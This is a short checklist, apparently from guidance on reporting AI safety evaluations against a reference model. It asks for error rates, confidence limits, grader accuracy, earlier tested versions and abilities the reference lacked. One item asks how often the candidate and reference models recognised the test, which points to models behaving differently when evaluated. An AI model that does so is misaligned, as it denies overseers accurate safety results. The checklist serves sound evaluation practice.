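- the error rate, the method of calculation, and the power for a stated true difference
- the upper confidence limit for the increase in every category and configuration, including those that failed
- the grader's error rates on each model's outputs, from human labels
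- the result for a model known to be riskier, and how often the candidate and the reference recognised the test
- how many earlier versions of the candidate took the same test, and what the developer changed after the final run
- the result against the safest earlier release as well as the latest one, and any absolute ceiling on the harm rate
- the dangerous abilities that the reference lacked, which the comparison can't cover
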